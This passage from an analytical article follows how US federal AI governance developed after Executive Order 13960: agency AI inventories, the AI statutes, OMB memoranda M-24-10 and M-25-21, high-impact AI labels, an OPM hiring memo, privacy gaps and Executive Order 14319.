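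Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Some of that also comes from better reporting, because nine agencies submitted uses for the first time. There is also evidence of real growth, as GAO found that use of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew about ninefold at selected agencies between 2023 and 2024. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said the 2025 increase probably came from better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

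Comparisons with earlier years are even less reliable. Brookings counts 710 uses in 2023, far fewer than GAO's 1,241 for 2022, but GAO's total included entries that agencies had not made public and research uses that they should have left out.

Sources also differ on the number of agencies. GovExec gives 56 for 2025, Brookings 41 and FedScoop roughly 40. One likely explanation is that the 56 include agencies that told OMB they had no AI, or that only certified common commercial uses, while Brookings counted agencies with individual entries. Lawrence and colleagues' figure of 220 is much higher because they counted bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration separately from their parent departments.

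The amount of AI that one inventory entry represents varies widely. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages as separate uses, occasionally several times, while others left them out. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe AI that agencies had already retired. A chatbot given to thousands of employees could appear as one entry, or only in the list of common uses. An OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative of Trump's second term.

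The combined list is best read as a partial catalog. Readers can use it to confirm that an agency has disclosed a particular system, but not to measure how much the government relies on AI or to rule out unlisted systems.

### Less paperwork or less information

OMB argues for collective reporting on practical grounds. So much office software now includes AI that listing every instance separately would be unworkable, and thousands of near-identical entries for email sorting would make the important systems hard to find. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had already asked agencies for aggregate metrics on uses that they did not have to list individually. In 2025 some agencies published separate lists of their commercial AI for the first time, which gave the public some information about everyday tools.

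Critics are more concerned about the riskier systems. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the VA's 2024 inventory had described how the department managed risks and protected veterans. The 2025 version had less detail. She said the VA might still be taking the same care, but the missing information gave her "a lot less confidence" that it was.

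The format is only partly to blame for this loss. It still has fields for testing, monitoring and appeals for deployed high-impact AI, so an agency that gives little detail there has either chosen to or has not done the work. The 2025 rules are more clearly at fault for letting agencies delete each use's identification number from their public lists. This saves agencies almost no effort and makes it much harder for outsiders to tell whether a renamed system is new, or whether one that has disappeared was retired.

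## How later laws and orders built on or replaced it

Later law gave OMB control of the inventory format, which the 2020 order had left to the CIO Council. Most of the detailed rules on federal AI now come from two statutes, a series of presidential orders and OMB's memoranda, but Executive Order 13960 appears to remain in force and unamended. The notes to the U.S. Code, as reproduced by the legal reference site CustomsMobile, contain the order's full text and record no amendment or revocation. OMB also cited the order as a legal basis for the 2025 inventories.

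### Two statutes

The AI in Government Act became law on 27 December 2020, 24 days after Trump signed the order. The act does not mention the order's nine principles. It gave OMB 270 days, until 23 September 2021, to issue a memorandum on how agencies should buy and use AI. The memorandum had to include best practices for reducing discriminatory effects and bias against legally protected groups, a subject none of the order's principles covers. OMB must update the memorandum at least every two years for a decade, and agencies have 180 days after each version to publish a plan for following it.

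OMB issued the first memorandum in March 2024, two and a half years late. That May, GAO found that OMB had met most of the act's requirements but had not yet given agencies a template for their plans.

The Advancing American AI Act of 23 December 2022 mentions the principles, but it only requires OMB to "consider" them when writing the memorandum, along with the recommendations of a national security commission and advice from outside experts. OMB could therefore leave out a principle after considering it.

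The act is firmer on inventories. Section 7225 writes into law the order's duties to prepare, share and publish an inventory, and puts OMB in charge of them. These duties had to begin within 60 days of enactment and run "for a period of 5 years", so they end in about February 2028. Unless Congress renews them, the inventories will then depend mainly on Order 13960, which has no end date but which any president can revoke. The act left out the order's requirement to check AI already in operation against the principles and to fix or retire whatever fails, so that requirement still rests on the order alone.

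Both statutes cover the independent regulatory agencies that the order excludes. The Federal Reserve Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must therefore keep inventories and follow OMB's AI memoranda, although the order's nine principles do not bind them.

### Biden's order and the missing roadmap

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned private AI, but section 10 built on the 2020 order. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, who took over coordinating work on the nine principles. OMB had to have agencies report more about risk in their inventories, and could replace the CIO Council's original instructions.

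Biden also gave OMB 150 days to set mandatory safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. He pointed OMB to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework for these safeguards, rather than to the nine principles.

Biden's Order 14110 also took the place of OMB's overdue roadmap. When a draft GAO report recommended that OMB publish the roadmap, OMB objected that Order 14110 had superseded the task by listing OMB's assignments and their deadlines. GAO accepted the list as sufficient and, in July 2024, closed the recommendation as implemented. That was reasonable given what the list contained, but OMB never wrote a roadmap, and the list lost its force six months later when Trump revoked the order.

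Biden's EO 14110 altered the guidance issued under Order 13960 but not the order's text. The Department of Education, however, told GAO that it regarded Order 13960 "as amended by EO 14110". If it had been amended, the revocation of Biden's order might have changed the 2020 order too.

OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, on the last day of Biden's deadline. M-24-10 created two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affects matters such as civil liberties, equal opportunity or access to essential services, while "safety-impacting" AI could harm people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to apply minimum practices to both categories by 1 December 2024, obtain an extension or a waiver, or stop using the AI.

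### What changed in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (CustomsMobile). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). It also required OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). Neither of Trump's orders revoked Order 13960, and agencies still had a statutory duty to keep inventories.

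OMB issued the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), on 3 April 2025. It kept the chief AI officers, the inventories and the idea of minimum practices, and merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI. It also refers to Order 13960 more often than Biden's memorandum did. Agencies must ensure that their AI is trustworthy, secure and accountable "in accordance with" the order, and must bring their internal policies into line with it. But M-25-21 never lists the order's nine principles, and it incorrectly cites section 6 for them instead of section 3.

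| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with an exception for fraud detection | Required only in exempt pilots, where possible |
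| Testing whether AI works worse for some demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

OMB merged some of the 15 practices when it reduced them to seven, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Independent evaluation, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. The loss of the notice requirement matters more. Under the 2024 rules, an agency had to notify someone if its AI deemed their transaction fraudulent. M-25-21 still requires agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but people are unlikely to challenge an AI system if nobody has told them about it.

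### From principles to minimum practices

The seven practices turn parts of the 2020 order into tasks that an auditor can check. OMB does not match them to the order's principles, so the pairings below are approximate.

| Practice for high-impact AI | Nearest principle | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | (c) Accurate, reliable and effective | Tests must reflect expected real-world outcomes, even if the vendor withholds its code |
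| Impact assessment | (b) Purposeful and performance-driven; (i) accountable | A written record of benefits, data, costs and effects on rights, an internal reviewer who did not develop the AI, and a signature accepting the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | (g) Regularly monitored | Agencies must look for changes in the AI, its data and the context of use |
| Operator training | (i) Accountable | Training must be periodic and specific to the system |
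| Human oversight and a fail-safe | (f) Responsible and traceable; (g) regularly monitored | Agencies "must" have a fail-safe where practicable, whereas the order says only that they "should" be able to switch AI off |
| Human review and appeal | None | The whole practice |
| Feedback from users and the public | None | The whole practice |

The disability agency from the earlier example could no longer argue that its vendor had trained the fraud model for the right task. It would have to test the model on claims like those it now handles, which come from every state. It would also have to explain in its impact assessment why data from a single state was fit for a national program. OMB still sets no pass mark, so the agency would decide how many false alarms to accept.

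Parts of the order have no equivalent among the practices. Operators must learn to interpret an AI system's output, but no practice requires the agency to make the output understandable to anyone else. The 2024 memorandum said agencies should not use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, a test similar to principle (b). M-25-21 drops that test. Because the seven practices apply only to high-impact AI, the nine principles remain the main government-wide standard for other uses, which made up almost 88% of those agencies listed individually in 2025.

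### The deadline and the waivers

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. If a high-impact use did not comply, the agency had to stop using the AI. By replacing M-24-10, OMB in effect extended the original deadline by 16 months. For the last year of that period, agencies could lawfully use high-impact AI without all the safeguards.

Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, and only if the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it is still valid. Agencies also had to publish a summary of each waiver by the April deadline. If a use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices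 it waived for each.

Agencies can also avoid all seven practices in an easier way, by deciding that a system does not meet the definition of high-impact AI. They can do this even for uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including law enforcement risk assessments, hiring and the detection of benefit fraud. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make this decision, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB can see it on request. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish summaries of both these decisions and waivers, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance gives instructions only for the waivers.

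### Which AI counts as risky

According to Brookings, the reporting test changed between the two administrations. In 2024 agencies had to report AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and in 2025 they had to report AI that was "the principal basis" for one. The 2025 test is narrower because AI can heavily influence a decision without being its principal basis.

The 2024 and 2025 OMB memoranda both define risky AI mainly as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a consequential decision or action. The 2024 memorandum also presumed that AI was risky if it was used to "control or significantly influence" one of the listed activities, and the agency had to treat it as risky or justify an exception. In 2025 OMB put "a principal basis" into the presumption too, so an agency can now argue that the list doesn't cover its system. A decision can have several principal bases,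 so an agency that asks whether AI was "the" principal basis is applying a stricter test than OMB wrote.

Machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices was among the uses that lost their risk label in 2025. If such a tool ranked incoming tips and agents read the highest-ranked ones first, the ranking would significantly influence what the FBI investigates. The 2024 presumption would then probably apply if the tool assessed the risk posed by individuals. Under the 2025 wording, the FBI could reply that an agent reads each tip before opening a case and that the tip, not its rank, justifies the decision.

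That reply works for the tips that agents read. If a genuine threat is ranked at the bottom of the list and nobody reads it, the ranking is the main reason nobody acted on it. M-25-21 covers this kind of harm, since its account of AI risk includes systems that fail to act without notifying anyone. The result therefore depends on whether the agency examines the decision to investigate or the decision to wait.

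### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) applied the test to recruitment in a memo of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Hiring is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes, but OPM concludes that several common uses of AI generally fall outside the definition, including summarizing applications and checking them against minimum qualifications. It reasons that if an official independently reviews the underlying record, that review, rather than the AI output, justifies the decision.

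OPM adds that, even if a person signs off on the result, an agency should treat the use as high-impact when officials simply approve what the AI produces or cannot trace a candidate's score to the hiring criteria and the candidate's own answers. Agencies must apply veterans' preference correctly, protect applicants' data and keep the process open to audit even when the use is not high-impact.

The administration argues that too much caution has drawbacks too. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the average time to hire at 87 days, against a target of 80, and reports that agencies were reading the high-impact standard too broadly. M-25-21 argues more broadly that safeguards should be proportionate to risk and that unnecessary requirements slow down useful AI. Some independent findings support this view. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, and the Federation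 of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors can struggle to work out at what point in a purchase they must assess risk.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to its treatment of applicant evaluation. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he points out that an AI summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices. He and OPM both note that the high-impact label only requires safeguards for a tool and does not ban it.

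His objection is strongest where agencies hope to save the most time. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and each application takes ten minutes to read. An official who reads them all spends 50 hours, so the AI saves little time. Spending one minute on each AI summary instead would take five hours, but the official would hardly have reviewed the record independently. OPM lets agencies establish the AI's accuracy partly by checking samples, which helps, but it also expects the official to consider the whole application. An agency that reports large time savings from such a tool should have to explain how its officials still considered each application in full.

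### How agencies used the new label

Brookings compared the risk labels in the 2024 and 2025 inventories for more than 1,000 uses that it could match by agency and name. Of the uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, agencies labeled 175, or 85%, high-impact in 2025. The other 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, lost their risk label. For more than half of these, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a risk label.

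These figures don't support a claim that agencies abandoned the risk labels, but they are incomplete. Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had labeled as risky in 2024, so it is unclear what happened to the other 144.

Across the full inventories, the number of uses with a risk label rose from 351 to 445, but their share fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Part of the fall is because NASA included hundreds of research uses. Even if none of NASA's uses were high-impact, the share at all other agencies would be only 14%.

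More seriously, over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB required. Agencies compiled these inventories before the April 2026 deadline, so a blank answer about testing does not prove that an agency broke the testing rules, but outsiders could not tell from the inventory whether the agency had done the testing. OMB told agencies to update their public inventories to reflect compliance with the deadline, so any blanks that remain after April are harder to excuse.

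Anex-Ries had raised a similar concern when OMB issued M-25-21. He told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the memorandum kept the core requirements but that its value would depend on whether agencies, including the Department of Government Efficiency, followed them.

### Gaps on privacy

OMB's guidance gives agencies little help with privacy, which the 2020 order mentions repeatedly. In March 2026, GAO compared the guidance with ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. OMB had addressed two of them (workforce skills and the ability to expand AI use with privacy protections in place). It had not fully addressed the other eight, which include auditing models that contain sensitive information, making sure people understand what they are consenting to, and weighing privacy against performance.

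M-25-21 requires an impact assessment to cover effects on privacy, but GAO found that OMB had not specified which known privacy risks agencies should consider. An agency could therefore complete the assessment but overlook, for example, the chance that a model will reveal personal details from its training data. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of such risks, and issue guidance on the eight challenges or help agencies share information about them. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

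### Rules for what models say

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. The order says it builds on Order 13960, but it regulates a different subject, the large language models that agencies buy. It sets two principles for these models. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that must not shape its answers.

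The 2025 principles, unlike those of 2020, apply to what a model produces and, through that output, to how the vendor built the model. Agencies must write the 2025 principles into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. Order 13960 has no comparable penalty for an agency that ignores its principles.

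An agency can violate the 2020 order even when it uses a model that meets the 2025 standard. For example, a chatbot that answers historical questions accurately and without partisan bias would meet the 2025 standard. If a disability agency then used it to rank claims for fraud without testing it on that task, the agency would breach the 2020 requirement to ensure that its use of AI is accurate.
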